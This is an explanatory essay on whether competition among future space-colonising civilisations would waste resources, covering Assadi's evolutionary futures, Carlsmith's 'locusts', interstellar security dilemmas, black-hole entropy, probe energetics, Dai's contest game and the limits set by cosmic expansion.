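In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi treats continued competition as the default. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition produces a world that hardly anyone would have chosen. His historical example is farming. An acre of crops fed more people than an acre of wild land, so farming communities grew larger and tended to beat hunter-gatherers in fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers. Nobody chose this outcome, and Stone Age people had no way to organise a worldwide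 refusal to farm.

Assadi thinks three things could stop wasteful competition from happening again. A world government, with a monopoly on force wherever people or their successors live, could ban practices that help in competition but that nobody wants. Independent powers could agree on such bans and enforce them together. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each power could ignore what the others were doing.

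People sometimes manage the second without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot over every day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Powers that could conquer each other have a harder problem. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would win a war 60% of the time, and they settle by giving that country 60% of whatever they dispute. The larger share makes it stronger, so it may soon demand more. If the weaker country expects this, it may prefer to fight now.

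### The chance that nothing stops it

If competition continues whenever all three safeguards are missing, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Assadi multiplies the steps:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

This is only a lower bound because a safeguard can exist and still fail. A world government might permit the competition, or it might rule for a million years and then break up into rivals. Someone who thinks each of the three is as likely to be missing as not gets a bound of 12.5%. (If humanity might die out first, that figure has to be multiplied by the chance that it doesn't.)

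Assadi concludes that to dismiss an evolutionary future, we would have to be very confident that at least one of the safeguards will exist, though we needn't be very confident in any particular one. If each has an 80% chance of existing, even when the earlier ones have failed, the lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future is only 0.8%. But a low bound isn't very reassuring, since the true probability could be far higher.

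The conditional probabilities matter because the safeguards are linked. Conquest is one route to a world government, and Assadi notes that the more technology favours defence, the bigger the lead a conqueror needs. So if nobody has conquered everyone else, that is some evidence that defence is strong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that defence is strong, and a world government arises 20% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't. If no world government has arisen, the chance that defence is weak falls from one half to one third. Multiplying the unconditional chances would therefore give too high a bound.

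A civilisation that spreads through space may also have to prevent wasteful competition more than once. In a footnote, Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the same problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet, but does not pursue it. If each meeting had a 10% chance of starting a competition that nobody could stop, a civilisation would have about a 12% chance of avoiding one across 20 meetings.

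### More time for selection

Technology now changes too quickly for selection to finish. By the time the best way to run a society at one level of technology has begun to spread, another invention has changed what works. Assadi argues that if technology eventually stops improving, whatever wins at that final level could keep winning indefinitely, with or without an open frontier.

Even a tiny advantage could eventually give one group almost everything. Suppose half the galaxies belong to owners whose habits let their holdings grow 0.1% per century relative to the other half's. After a million years, with no change in technology, those owners would hold about 22,000 times as much as the others. This assumes that galaxies can still change hands, by force or by trade. If they can't, each owner keeps the share it originally settled, and selection can work only inside each owner's borders.

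Strong defence could therefore protect even people with very uncompetitive habits. Assadi cites the Andaman Islanders, who kept hunting and gathering while farmers took over the good land on the continents, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. That protection lasted only until other people learned to cross oceans. Assadi suggests that groups with uncompetitive values might compete hard for a while and return to those values once they were safe, which is Shulman's plan. He thinks it unclear whether technology will favour defence in the end, and whether people would give up consumption now for a benefit so far away.

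By the time agents are safe, competition may also have changed what they want. If agents who use resources for anything except reproduction gradually lose out, those who eventually decide the future will do so by the values that competition favored. Claiming the last of the reachable universe would end the competition but would not reverse this change in values.

### Rivals who won't bargain

Most of the rivals in Assadi's account would like to stop if they could trust one another. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such problems, since everyone involved wants a solution and better technology may make promises easier to trust. He worries more about locusts. He compares holding back in the hope that they will do the same to cooperating with a leopard, because locusts would rather burn a galaxy than keep it and so have nothing to gain from a deal.

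If a galaxy is easy to defend, locusts are only unpleasant neighbours. If it isn't, everyone within their reach has to keep up with their weapons, and the standing cost *s* stays high for as long as the locusts last. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours the defender. His reaction is "Wow." He is surprised that anyone is so sure, though he doesn't claim to know the physics better than they do.

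Locusts may never appear, and Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to search all possible values for the ones that defeat any bargain. But locusts could evolve without anyone deliberately creating them. Agents who begin to value power or growth for its own sake might gain a slight advantage, and selection could then gradually turn a population into locusts. An audience member pointed out to Carlsmith that half-locusts would come first, which is somewhat encouraging because an agent that wants anything besides growth still has a reason to make a deal.

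Carlsmith also doubts that we can rank competitors on a single scale. A shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. If strategies can beat one another in a circle, there might be no lasting winner of the kind Assadi describes, even with fixed technology. The owners of a fully settled universe might keep changing their methods and weapons to counter whichever strategy was winning.

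A universe full of locusts might still have some value. To keep winning, they would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and become as intelligent as they could. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious. Competition might also keep producing new kinds of creature, as ecosystems do, rather than copies of one. Carlsmith is less hopeful about love and friendship, since locusts may find cooperation useful without being kind to the weak. He also expects them to keep fighting wars. He compares the question of whether such a universe has value to how we feel about nature as it is now. Anyone who thinks wild nature is good on balance might lose less from a locust victory than Shulman's example suggests.

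### Colonies that become strangers

In a 2018 article for Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argues that even colonists with peaceful intentions would probably end up fighting. Torres draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* and on theories of how states behave when nobody rules over them.

Colonists on different worlds would evolve apart, and they would probably redesign their own bodies and minds faster than evolution could change them. Eventually neighbours might be unable to talk to each other, or even to tell whether the other could feel pain. Each would have trouble distinguishing a neighbour's defences from preparations for an attack. When one arms to be safe, the other arms in reply, and both end up in more danger. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma.

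On Earth, people protect themselves from attack by setting up a government that can punish attackers. Torres doubts that this would work among the stars, because help would arrive too late. The planet Gliese 581 d, which is close by astronomical standards, is about 20 light-years away. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about 80 years to reach it, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to return. Threats of retaliation might not work either, since a victim with a huge number of possible attackers might not know whom to strike. A civilisation that can't deter its neighbours may attack first because it fears what they might do later, even if it wishes them no harm.

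Milan Cirkovic, who co-wrote the argument for waiting until the universe cools, answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He finds Torres's picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and calls it Hobbesian, after Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a ruler would live in a state of war.

Much of Cirkovic's reply concerns motives. Aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin come from natural selection, and he expects our successors to leave them behind once they can copy and redesign themselves at will. This doesn't answer the security dilemma, which can arise from uncertainty alone, even between neighbours who are not aggressive. It is also hard to reconcile with a later passage in his paper, where he imagines an agent that wants only spaceships competing with one that wants only paperclips. He says the first would easily defeat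 the second and be more likely to fill the universe with its values. If he is right, selection still operates on minds that have left biology behind, and it favours locust-like minds whose goals help them spread.

Torres's points about distance are stronger, but only at the scale of a galaxy or more, where messages take millennia or millions of years and the delays cause some of the trouble he expects. A message crosses the solar system in minutes or hours, and the delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those ancient empires coped with.

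Distance also hinders attackers. Cirkovic thinks that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in scouting, supply and concentrating their forces. Like Sandberg, he also thinks they could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. Torres also mentioned weapons that could destroy entire galaxies, but Cirkovic calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take tens or hundreds of millions of years and as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy. Torres could reply that an attacker, unlike a police force, can plan a long journey in advance, and that a frightened neighbour may want to destroy a colony rather than rob it.

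Cirkovic also argues that nobody would fight over a star while billions of others stood undefended. This is a good reason to expect peace during the frontier phase, but not once every star has an owner. He briefly considers a fully colonised Milky Way and suggests that raiders would do better to seek undefended resources in other nearby galaxies, but this only moves the frontier outwards. Once settlement is complete, his case for peace has to rest on strong defence and on our successors being mild-tempered.

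### A reason to want a neighbour's mass

Even a mild-tempered civilisation might want its neighbour's galaxy if the two galaxies were worth more together than apart. This could be true for a physical reason. Computing and most other useful work create entropy, roughly disorder, which has to go somewhere. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) explain in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that erasing one bit of error uses up one bit of negentropy, the capacity to absorb more entropy. How much a civilisation can ever do therefore depends on how much of this capacity its matter has left.

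In January 1998, Wei Dai took up a fact that Hanson had mentioned on a mailing list. The maximum entropy of ordinary matter usually grows in proportion to its mass, but a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. Black holes get colder as they grow, and a joule of waste heat carries more entropy into a colder body, so each ton added to the hole lets it absorb more entropy than the ton before.

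Suppose two neighbours have one unit of mass each, and a black hole with one unit of mass can hold one unit of entropy. Two separate holes can hold 1² + 1² = 2 units in total, while one combined hole can hold (1 + 1)² = 4 units.

They would get slightly less than 4 by merging two existing holes, because merging black holes lose energy as gravitational waves (Physics World, *Physicists find unexpected connection between black hole mergers and thermodynamics*). If a twentieth of the mass escaped this way, the merged hole would hold 1.9², or about 3.6 units. They would also have to bring the mass together, which takes energy and becomes impossible once cosmic expansion has carried them too far apart.

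With more owners, the gain from joining is much larger. If a thousand equal owners each keep a separate black hole, they forgo 99.9% of the capacity they could have together, even if they never fight.

The square law also makes war more attractive. If value grew only in proportion to mass, an even chance of winning both units or losing everything would be worth 1 unit on average, the same as staying at home, so any destruction would make war the worse choice. Under the square law, the same gamble is worth half of 4, or 2 units. Each neighbour would do better on average by fighting, as long as the war destroyed less than about 29% of their combined mass.

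A voluntary merger achieves the same gain without the destruction. If the neighbours split the joint hole's capacity equally, each gets 2 units for certain, which is better than an even-odds war that destroys any mass. A neighbour that is sure to win still has a reason to attack, since it would keep all 4 units if no mass were destroyed. It would prefer an equal merger only if conquest destroyed more than 29% of the mass, although the weaker side could offer it more than half of the capacity. Both would also have to trust whoever controlled the hole, because neither could simply take its mass back out.

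All this matters less if civilisations can avoid creating entropy. The post *Negentropy Overrated?* points out that reversible computers, whose every step can be undone, seem able to run without creating any. They can also imitate ordinary computers with fairly little extra time and memory, so a civilisation that mainly valued computation might have little use for a giant black hole. But real computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which creates entropy. Bennett and colleagues add that the most realistic models of computers also lose negentropy to a kind of friction that increases with speed. A patient civilisation could make its supply of negentropy last much longer, but it would still benefit from having more.

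Bennett and colleagues also dispute the argument that a civilisation should save its resources until the universe cools. They argue that a civilisation can move its entropy into other matter under its control at any time, without giving up a larger gain later. Waiting becomes worthwhile only when it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the temperature differences within it. If they are right, rivals who dare not wait lose far less than the earlier argument implied. But rivals also have another reason to want each other's territory, because even burnt-out matter could trap background radiation, which would stay warmer than the cooling universe outside and so become a new source of usable work.

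### Waste or a change of values

Torres's argument predicts waste because *s* stays high when colonies can't trust one another to disarm, even though every colony would be better off if they all did. The square law predicts waste only if neighbours fight over their mass or fail to pool it. They would all gain from an agreement they could trust, and their cooperation would begin with settlement.

Locusts would cause both kinds of loss. Others would need weapons against them, which would add to *s*, and any galaxies the locusts won would be used for ends that the previous owners don't share.

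Assadi's argument is mainly about whose values survive. Competition might impose large costs on bystanders, but the evolutionary future he describes could also come about with almost no weapons built or galaxies burnt, if owners with more competitive habits slowly acquired everyone else's territory. In that case *s* would be close to zero, and someone could accept Assadi's whole argument and still agree with Shulman that the waste ends once the reachable universe has been claimed.

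## How much would the race itself burn?

If the race burns nearly everything, its ending is little comfort. Hanson's model gives no figure for how much the race burns, *b*, and Shulman's argument depends on *b* being modest. A civilisation that wants to beat its neighbours to a galaxy can use resources to make its probes faster or to send more of them.

### What speed requires

The energy of a fast craft depends on its Lorentz factor,

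γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is its speed and *c* is the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is (γ − 1) times its rest energy, which is the energy its mass would release if someone converted all of it. The table ignores cosmic expansion.

| Speed | γ | Kinetic energy (multiples of rest energy) | Arrival behind light after a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9*c* | 2.3 | 1.3 | 111 million years |
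| 0.99*c* | 7.1 | 6.1 | 10.1 million years |
| 0.999*c* | 22.4 | 21.4 | 1.0 million years |
| 0.9999*c* | 70.7 | 69.7 | 0.1 million years |

Reaching 0.99*c* takes nearly five times as much energy as reaching 0.9*c*, and each additional nine multiplies the energy by between three and four. Each step removes about nine tenths of the remaining delay behind light. Going from 0.999*c* to 0.9999*c* therefore takes about 32 times as much energy per year saved as going from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c*.

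A civilisation with no rivals would soon stop trying to make its probes faster. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) calculates that probes at 0.9*c* can reach about 72% of the volume that light could, and probes at 0.99*c* about 97%, so going even faster adds at most 3%. But a civilisation in a race may still want the extra speed. A rival at 0.999*c* reaches a galaxy a billion light-years away nine million years before a probe at 0.99*c*, and launching the slower probe a few centuries earlier doesn't make up for that. Diminishing returns alone won't stop the two sides from building ever faster probes to beat each other.

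Even so, the race would use very little matter if the probes are light and the engines are perfect. Suppose a civilisation sends a 30-gram payload to each of 20 billion galaxies, fast enough to arrive one year behind light after travelling a billion light-years. That requires a γ of about 22,000. Each probe would weigh about 1.3 tonnes at launch, including fuel for braking, and launching it would take the energy in 30,000 tonnes of matter. All the launches together would use less than a hundred-thousandth of the Moon's mass. If the civilisation converted the whole Sun to energy to launch the same payloads, they would arrive about ten microseconds behind light.

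No known material could survive such speeds, and real engines perform worse than ideal ones. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates how heavy a probe must be at launch to bring a 30-gram payload to a stop at its destination, using different kinds of rocket.

| Speed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 79 grams | 20 kilograms | 31 tonnes |
| 0.8*c* | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
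| 0.99*c* | 3.2 kilograms | 1.3 billion tonnes | 2.9 × 10²⁴ tonnes |

How much the race would burn depends on the engines. A fission-powered probe braking from 0.99*c* would have about one and a half times the mass of Jupiter, so racers with only fission engines could burn whole planetary systems for speed. Racers with antimatter would need a few kilograms per probe.

### Sandberg's model of a race

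In *Space races*, Sandberg assumes a mature civilisation that can convert matter into energy freely. It makes a fraction *f* of the mass *R* available for expansion into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. If the probes share this energy equally, each has a Lorentz factor of 1/*f* and a speed of *c*√(1 − *f*²). Making half the mass into probes lets them travel at 87% of light speed. Using only a tenth raises this to 99.5% but produces a fifth as many probes.

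Sandberg then asks how to settle a whole sphere of space so that probes reach the last site as early as possible. Probes to nearby sites can fly slowly, which leaves more energy for the distant ones. In the best plan, all the probes arrive at the same time, each at a speed proportional to the distance it must travel, with the farthest approaching the speed of light. About 27% of *R* goes into the probes and 73% into launching them, for an average Lorentz factor of 3.7.

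That 73% is a share of the launch budget, which can be a tiny part of what the civilisation will eventually own. By Sandberg's figures, the mass of one solar system is enough to send more than 5 million kilograms of probes towards every one of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. (Redoing the division gives 54 million.)

Dust and gas limit the speed. A grain of dust can hit a fast probe with the energy of a bomb, and gas strikes its front like a beam of protons. Sandberg estimates that in gas of interstellar density, a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12. A one-metre rod with a front of only one square centimetre could reach a γ of 96, or about 0.99995*c*, before getting that hot.

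If collisions are the main danger, the number of probes needed to get one through rises exponentially with distance. A trip with one expected fatal collision per probe needs about 3 probes, one with ten needs 22,000, and one with twenty needs nearly 500 million. As Sandberg notes, a trip therefore tends to need either a few probes or a vast swarm of the smallest ones possible.

A poorer group can catch up by settling nearby systems first and using their resources to launch faster probes later. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends probes at 0.83*c* to a target 200 light-years away, which they reach in 240 years. Its rival can manage only 0.55*c* and would take 361 years. If the rival first gathers resources from its neighbourhood, it can arrive after 214 years, including the time spent gathering. To arrive first, it has to gather for between 7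 and 40 years, since less gives it too little energy and more gives the other side too long a lead.

Even if everyone keeps burning more territory to go faster, the territory needed stays small because the volume of space grows so quickly with distance. Raising γ from 2 to 100 million makes the sphere that supplies the resources only 464 times as wide, and one solar system is enough for the launches at γ = 2. Sandberg concludes that the model doesn't support the view that large-scale settlement wastes significant resources.

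He makes an exception for very large numbers of probes, which can use up any amount of matter. Once both sides have reached the top speed their probes can survive, more energy per probe gains nothing, but each extra probe adds another chance to win, because it might arrive slightly earlier or the rival's probe might fail on the way. A civilisation might even launch probes that will probably be lost.

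### One launch or thousands of hops

The energy the race burns also depends on how many colonies take part. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, a single solar system launches probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe lands, copies itself and settles the stars around it. They estimate that the first launches need the Sun's output over about six hours, less than a ten-trillionth of what it emits in its lifetime.

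Heavier probes don't change this much. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* assumes 50-tonne probes, mostly shielding, with 100 or 1,000 sent to each galaxy in case most are lost. Launching these trillions of probes takes about 0.1% of the Sun's output over a few thousand years, which equals its full output for a few years. The Sun supplies all the energy, so every other galaxy is still intact when its owners arrive.

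Hanson's colonists travel by short hops, so every colony along the way has to launch its own probes, and a small loss at each stop is repeated across the whole settled volume. Many hops also allow many generations of selection. At 30 light-years a hop, a lineage needs more than 3,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. If burning more gave some colonists a 1% advantage per generation, their share relative to everyone else's would grow about 250-trillion-fold during that crossing, compared with 2% over two generations.

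In Hanson's model, colonists make short hops because long trips destroy too many probes. If nine in ten are lost every ten light-years, as in the earlier example, a direct flight of 1,000 light-years needs 10¹⁰⁰ probes. If probes can survive much longer trips, the direct route is faster because nobody has to wait for a colony to grow. The loss rate therefore affects both how many sites burn resources and how long selection has to change the colonists.

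The expansion of the universe gives slower probes another reason to stop. A coasting probe gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it, so the 72% and 97% figures above are too high for probes that never re-accelerate. In Armstrong's calculations for *Space races*, a probe launched once at half the speed of light travels up to 1.24 billion parsecs (a parsec is about 3.26 light-years). One that stops every billion years to regain its speed travels up to 2.31 billion, which brings more than six times as many galaxies within range. The benefit is much smaller for probes already close to light speed. Either way, probes would stop only a handful of times over the whole race, far fewer than the thousands of generations in Hanson's model.

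The blog post *Relativistic Colonization* argues that racers would burn far more than any of this suggests. In its scenario, the probes gather matter on the way, copy themselves and carry whole societies that keep improving their engines. When they reach a galaxy, there are enough of them to settle all of it at once, so they could overtake dormant probes that left thousands of years earlier but have to spread from a single landing site.

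But a moving society has to bring any matter it gathers up to its own speed by throwing other matter backwards. The faster it goes, the more it must throw away for each unit of useful energy. The post concludes that a large proportion of the reachable universe's resources, perhaps most, would end up as rocket fuel.

A commenter objected that picking up fuel would slow the probes down too much, and that a straight flight at 0.99*c* would beat a winding one at 0.999*c*. The commenter is right about winding routes, because the faster craft loses its advantage if its path is more than 0.9% longer, which means averaging about 8 degrees off the direct line. The author replied that probes could stop rarely enough to average over 0.9*c*, and would compete to make as few stops as possible. That concedes much of the objection, since a probe that rarely stops leaves most of the matter around its route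 alone. The post doesn't estimate how much such a fleet could gather.

### Faster ships or more ships

In a 2026 online exchange, Wei Dai and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether burning more resources would win a larger share of the universe. Greenblatt thought rivals who never negotiated would still burn only a small fraction of the resources they could reach. He argued that a tiny share of these would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more wouldn't help. He added that he wasn't very confident and hadn't looked into the question seriously, because the answer didn't seem to affect anything he cared about.

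Dai first replied with a language model's argument that racers would have to convert almost everything within reach into propulsion, because the energy needed grows without limit as they approach the speed of light, and braking requires still more fuel. Another participant pointed out that this conclusion didn't follow without numbers. Once racers are close enough to the speed of light, going faster brings no meaningful advantage. Most matter also lies between the starting point and the far edge, and by the time anyone has landed and begun to harvest it, the frontier will have moved far ahead.

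The energy grows without limit, but the calculation with the 30-gram payload shows that it can grow enormously and still be a negligible part of a star. Dai accepted that the passage wasn't conclusive and argued instead that rivals could gain an advantage by sending more colony ships, along with warships and escorts, rather than faster ones.

Dai also asked whether Greenblatt's side was assuming that ships could fly directly across the universe, or that a star takes millions or billions of years to harvest. If ships can instead compete only over distances up to about ten times the usual gap between neighbouring galaxies, colonies in the middle would keep finding new targets within range. If small black holes can also quickly turn a star's matter into radiation, those colonies would have the energy to fight over the targets.

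Toby Ord, who joined the discussion later, had once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of a galaxy's resources. After spending some time on the question, he lowered his credence to about 30%. He noticed that Hanson never estimates the fraction lost, which could be less than a millionth. For example, racers might use most of the starlight emitted during the race and still leave nearly all future starlight, as well as the mass of the stars.

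Ord doubted that speed would burn most of the value, because going faster brings diminishing returns and requires extra shielding, and because a star is hard to use up quickly. He thought that probes could probably reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, which would leave little time for selection to produce locusts, though he was less sure about travel between galaxies. But he agreed that sending more and more ships to win each new system might lead to the waste Hanson feared. He didn't think anyone yet had a strong argument either way.

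### A contest over the second galaxy

Dai illustrated the argument about numbers with a simple game. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. One burns an amount *x* of its half on the contest and the other burns *y*. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort, so the first player ends up with

*U* = (0.5 − *x*) + *x*/(*x* + *y*).

If a player burns slightly more, it loses that amount from its first galaxy and gains *y*/(*x* + *y*)² times as much in the second. It should stop when the loss equals the gain, which happens when *y* = (*x* + *y*)². The other player faces the same choice, so *x* = *y*. The condition then becomes *x* = 4*x*², so each player burns a quarter of a galaxy.

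Together they burn half of the first galaxy. They burn none of the second, because burning it would win them nothing more. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had burnt nothing and split the second galaxy evenly, each would have 1. The share burnt in the race, *b*, is half a galaxy out of two, or 25%.

The race wastes more when there are more rivals. If ten equal rivals shared the first galaxy, each would burn 90% of its share, so together they would burn 90% of the galaxy.

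The loss also depends heavily on whether galaxies come within reach one at a time or all at once. Suppose the two original players, who start with one galaxy between them, compete for nine more. If the nine come within reach one after another, the players burn half a galaxy each time, or 4.5 of the ten in all. If all nine are within reach from the start, the players would like to burn more than they own, but they can burn only the galaxy they start with. They keep the other nine, so the loss is 10%. Direct launches are like the all-at-once case, because the fuel comes only from home. Hops are more like the one-at-a-time case, because each new territory helps supply the fight over the next.

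### How fast a star can burn

The game assumes that a player can spend half its galaxy before the next one is claimed. Building the equipment to collect starlight might not take long. The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives, as a subjective opinion, a range of 20 to 60 years for completing a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star. The post also warns that interstellar competition would squander resources, but doesn't estimate how much.

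However, a finished swarm can't make its star release energy faster. A colony that captured all the light of a Sun-like star for a million years would use less than a ten-millionth of the star's mass. If each player in Dai's game could spend only that share of its half before the second galaxy was gone, the contest would burn almost none of their resources, however badly both wanted to win.

Feeding the star to a black hole releases far more energy, but the escaping light pushes back on the matter falling in. If this pressure limits engineered black holes as it limits natural ones, a hole with the Sun's mass would take roughly 20 million years to swallow another Sun. By then, the frontier would be about 20 million light-years from the colony, eight times the distance from us to Andromeda.

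The small black holes that Dai suggested avoid this by radiating away their own mass. A hole that does so within a few thousand years can weigh only about a million tonnes, so a civilisation would need about 2 × 10²¹ of them to burn one star. Nothing in known physics obviously forbids this, but it's a much bigger assumption than a Dyson swarm.

As in Hanson's model, racers also have a reason not to wait for slow sources of energy, since others would claim the sites ahead. A colony can catch up after a short stop if it can fly faster than the front. If it harvests for 40 years and then launches at 0.999*c*, it will overtake a front moving at 0.99*c* about 4,400 years later. But once the front is moving at the highest speed probes can survive, a colony that falls behind can't catch up, however much energy it has.

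### What more ships would win

The game's other main assumption is that each side's share is proportional to its effort. This is exactly true if every probe has the same random spread of arrival times and the first to land takes the site. A side that sends two thirds of the probes will then win two thirds of the time.

Sending more probes does little to help a civilisation win a race in which position matters more than luck. Suppose a galaxy is 1,000 light-years closer to one civilisation and both send probes at the same top speed. If arrival times vary by only a decade or so, the farther civilisation will lose whether it sends ten probes or ten billion. Extra probes would be worth sending only to galaxies near the border, where the two sides are almost equally close. If arrival times vary by thousands of years, that border zone could be very wide.

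We can adjust the game so that each player's share of the second galaxy is *x*ᵏ/(*x*ᵏ + *y*ᵏ), where *k* measures how strongly effort affects the outcome. The same calculation gives an equilibrium in which each player burns *k*/4 of a galaxy.

| *k* | Share won by spending twice as much as the rival | Part of the first galaxy burnt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 51.7% | 5% |
| 1 (Dai's game) | 66.7% | 50% |
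| 2 | 80% | 100% |

With *k* = 2, the players burn the whole first galaxy to compete for the second, and each ends up with what it had at the start. With *k* = 0.1, an arms race in ships would burn very little. Dai chose *k* = 1 to convey an intuition, and nobody in the exchange derived that value from the physics of travel.

Warships could make *k* larger if a colony that has just landed can't defend itself and the bigger fleet usually takes the site. They could also keep the contest going after the first landing, which would give slow sources of energy, such as black holes fed over millions of years, time to matter.

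### The calculation that is missing

The most useful number to work out would be the fraction of its mass-energy that a colony can release and use while it still has something to win. The mass-weighted average of this fraction over all territory is an upper limit on the share of their mass-energy that colonies can burn in the race. If they can use only starlight and the front passes within a million years, the limit is below a ten-millionth, and Greenblatt would be right whatever the value of *k*.

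If the fraction turned out to be a tenth or more, the contest would matter, and someone would have to simulate two or more civilisations sending probes through a realistic map of galaxies. The simulation would need estimates of how many probes fail per light-year, how much their arrival times vary and how long a new colony takes to launch its own probes. It would show how many hops the race involves and how much territory a civilisation gains by sending an extra probe. But the estimate most likely to change the answer is how quickly a civilisation in a hurry could burn a star.

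## Does the frontier ever close?

Shulman's colonists can stop burning galaxies only if there is eventually nothing left to claim, and he relies on cosmic expansion to bring that about. Expansion also determines how long neighbours can threaten one another afterwards, because it eventually carries most of them out of contact.

### Why travel has a limit

The expansion of space limits how far a traveller can get only if it stays fast enough. On a map of the galaxies as they are spaced today, each light-year of flight covers less distance as space expands, because the real distances grow while the map stays the same. In the standard model of cosmology, where the expansion keeps accelerating, distances between galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light will then cover half as much of the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before, and these shrinking distances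 add up to a finite total. If the expansion slowed down enough instead, the total could grow without limit.

Ord estimates that light leaving now can eventually reach places up to 16.5 billion light-years away, measured in today's distances. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, gets 16.7 billion from slightly different measurements of the expansion. Each year, the limit shrinks by about a light-year, and about three of the 20 billion galaxies inside it become unreachable.

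The reachable universe loses three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion. By Ord's figures, a civilisation that waited a million years before launching would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, and one that waited 100 million years would lose 2%. The loss becomes large only with delays of around a billion years, at about 20%. Almost all the hurry in a race therefore comes from rivals, since a civilisation without them could wait millions of years and lose little.

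### The last arrivals

Settlers travelling at almost the speed of light would get to half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. The gap between the settlement front and the limit of the reachable universe halves every 12 billion years but never disappears, so the frontier fades out gradually and has no closing date.

Colonies can still reach one another long after most galaxies have owners. When the front has passed half of the galaxies, it has covered 79% of the distance to the limit. A craft launched at that date can travel at most the remaining 21% of that distance, wherever it starts. The other rows of this table are calculated the same way, assuming evenly spread galaxies and travel at almost light speed.

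| Years from now | Galaxies settled | Range of a craft launched then, on today's map | Galaxies within that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 50% | 3.4 billion light-years | 180 million |
| 60 billion | 90% | 570 million light-years | 800,000 |
| 100 billion | 99% | 55 million light-years | 750 |
| 136 billion | 99.9% | 6 million light-years | 1 |

When 99% of galaxies have owners, a typical colony still has hundreds of galaxies within reach. By then, colonies near the starting point will have lived alongside their neighbours for almost 100 billion years, with nothing unclaimed nearby. If rivals keep spending resources against one another after settlement, they will have plenty of time to do it.

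Contact with home ends much sooner for most colonies. A craft can travel out and back only if its destination is less than half the limit away, or about 8.2 billion light-years. Seven eighths of the reachable galaxies are farther than that. Colonists who settle there can never return or send a message home, which would make rules set at home harder to enforce.

### When groups of galaxies lose touch

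Gravity holds some galaxies together while expansion separates the rest. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which has about 55 members. Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, simulated the future of the group and its surroundings. Within about 30 billion years, the bound groups stop gaining or losing mass, and everything outside the Local Group eventually recedes beyond the reach of light. Groups elsewhere become isolated in the same way. After this causal separation, nothing that happens in one group can affect another.

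Estimates of the date vary. *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (2007) gives about 100 billion years for the Local Group to lose contact with everything else. Ord calculates about 150 billion and cites another estimate of 175 billion. The estimates are closer than they look, because the range shrinks so quickly. According to *The expanding universe* (2017), anything now more than 92 million light-years away will be out of reach when the universe is 100 billion years old. The Virgo cluster, 50 million light-years away, will go out of reach about 10 billion years later. By 150 billion years the range will be about six million light-years, too short to reach a neighbouring group.

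Physics therefore ends rivalry between groups, but it brings rivals within the same group closer together. Suppose one civilisation holds the Milky Way and another holds Andromeda. The two galaxies will have merged by the time the Local Group is alone, and the smaller galaxies around them will have too within about 450 billion years. Each civilisation's stars will then orbit through the other's territory. In a cluster like Virgo, the owners of about a thousand galaxies would stay within reach of one another.

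Civilisations in the same group of galaxies could remain neighbours for far longer than any two groups do, since the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. If civilisations save their resources until the universe is cold, they will do nearly everything they care about after the groups have separated, when their only possible rivals are in their own group.

### The outermost shell

Colonists at the edge of the reachable universe have nothing left to race for. How much of the universe this protects depends on how far colonists travel between stops. If each hop covers a tenth of the final radius, the last hop fills everything outside the inner nine tenths. The inner part holds 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the volume, which leaves 27.1% for the outermost shell. When each hop covers a fraction *h* of the radius, the outermost shell holds

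1 − (1 − *h*)³,

or roughly 3*h* when *h* is small.

This is only the share that nobody has a reason to burn in a race. Colonists nearer the centre may also keep some of what they have. One way to estimate how much is to assume that they play Dai's game again for every new shell. In that game, two equal rivals together burn resources equal to half of what the new territory contains.

| Length of each hop (share of final radius) | Share in the outermost shell | Share burnt in repeated games |
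|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 1/5 | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| 1/10 | 27.1% | 49.5% |
| 1/20 | 14.3% | 49.9% |
| 1/100 | 3.0% | 50.0% |

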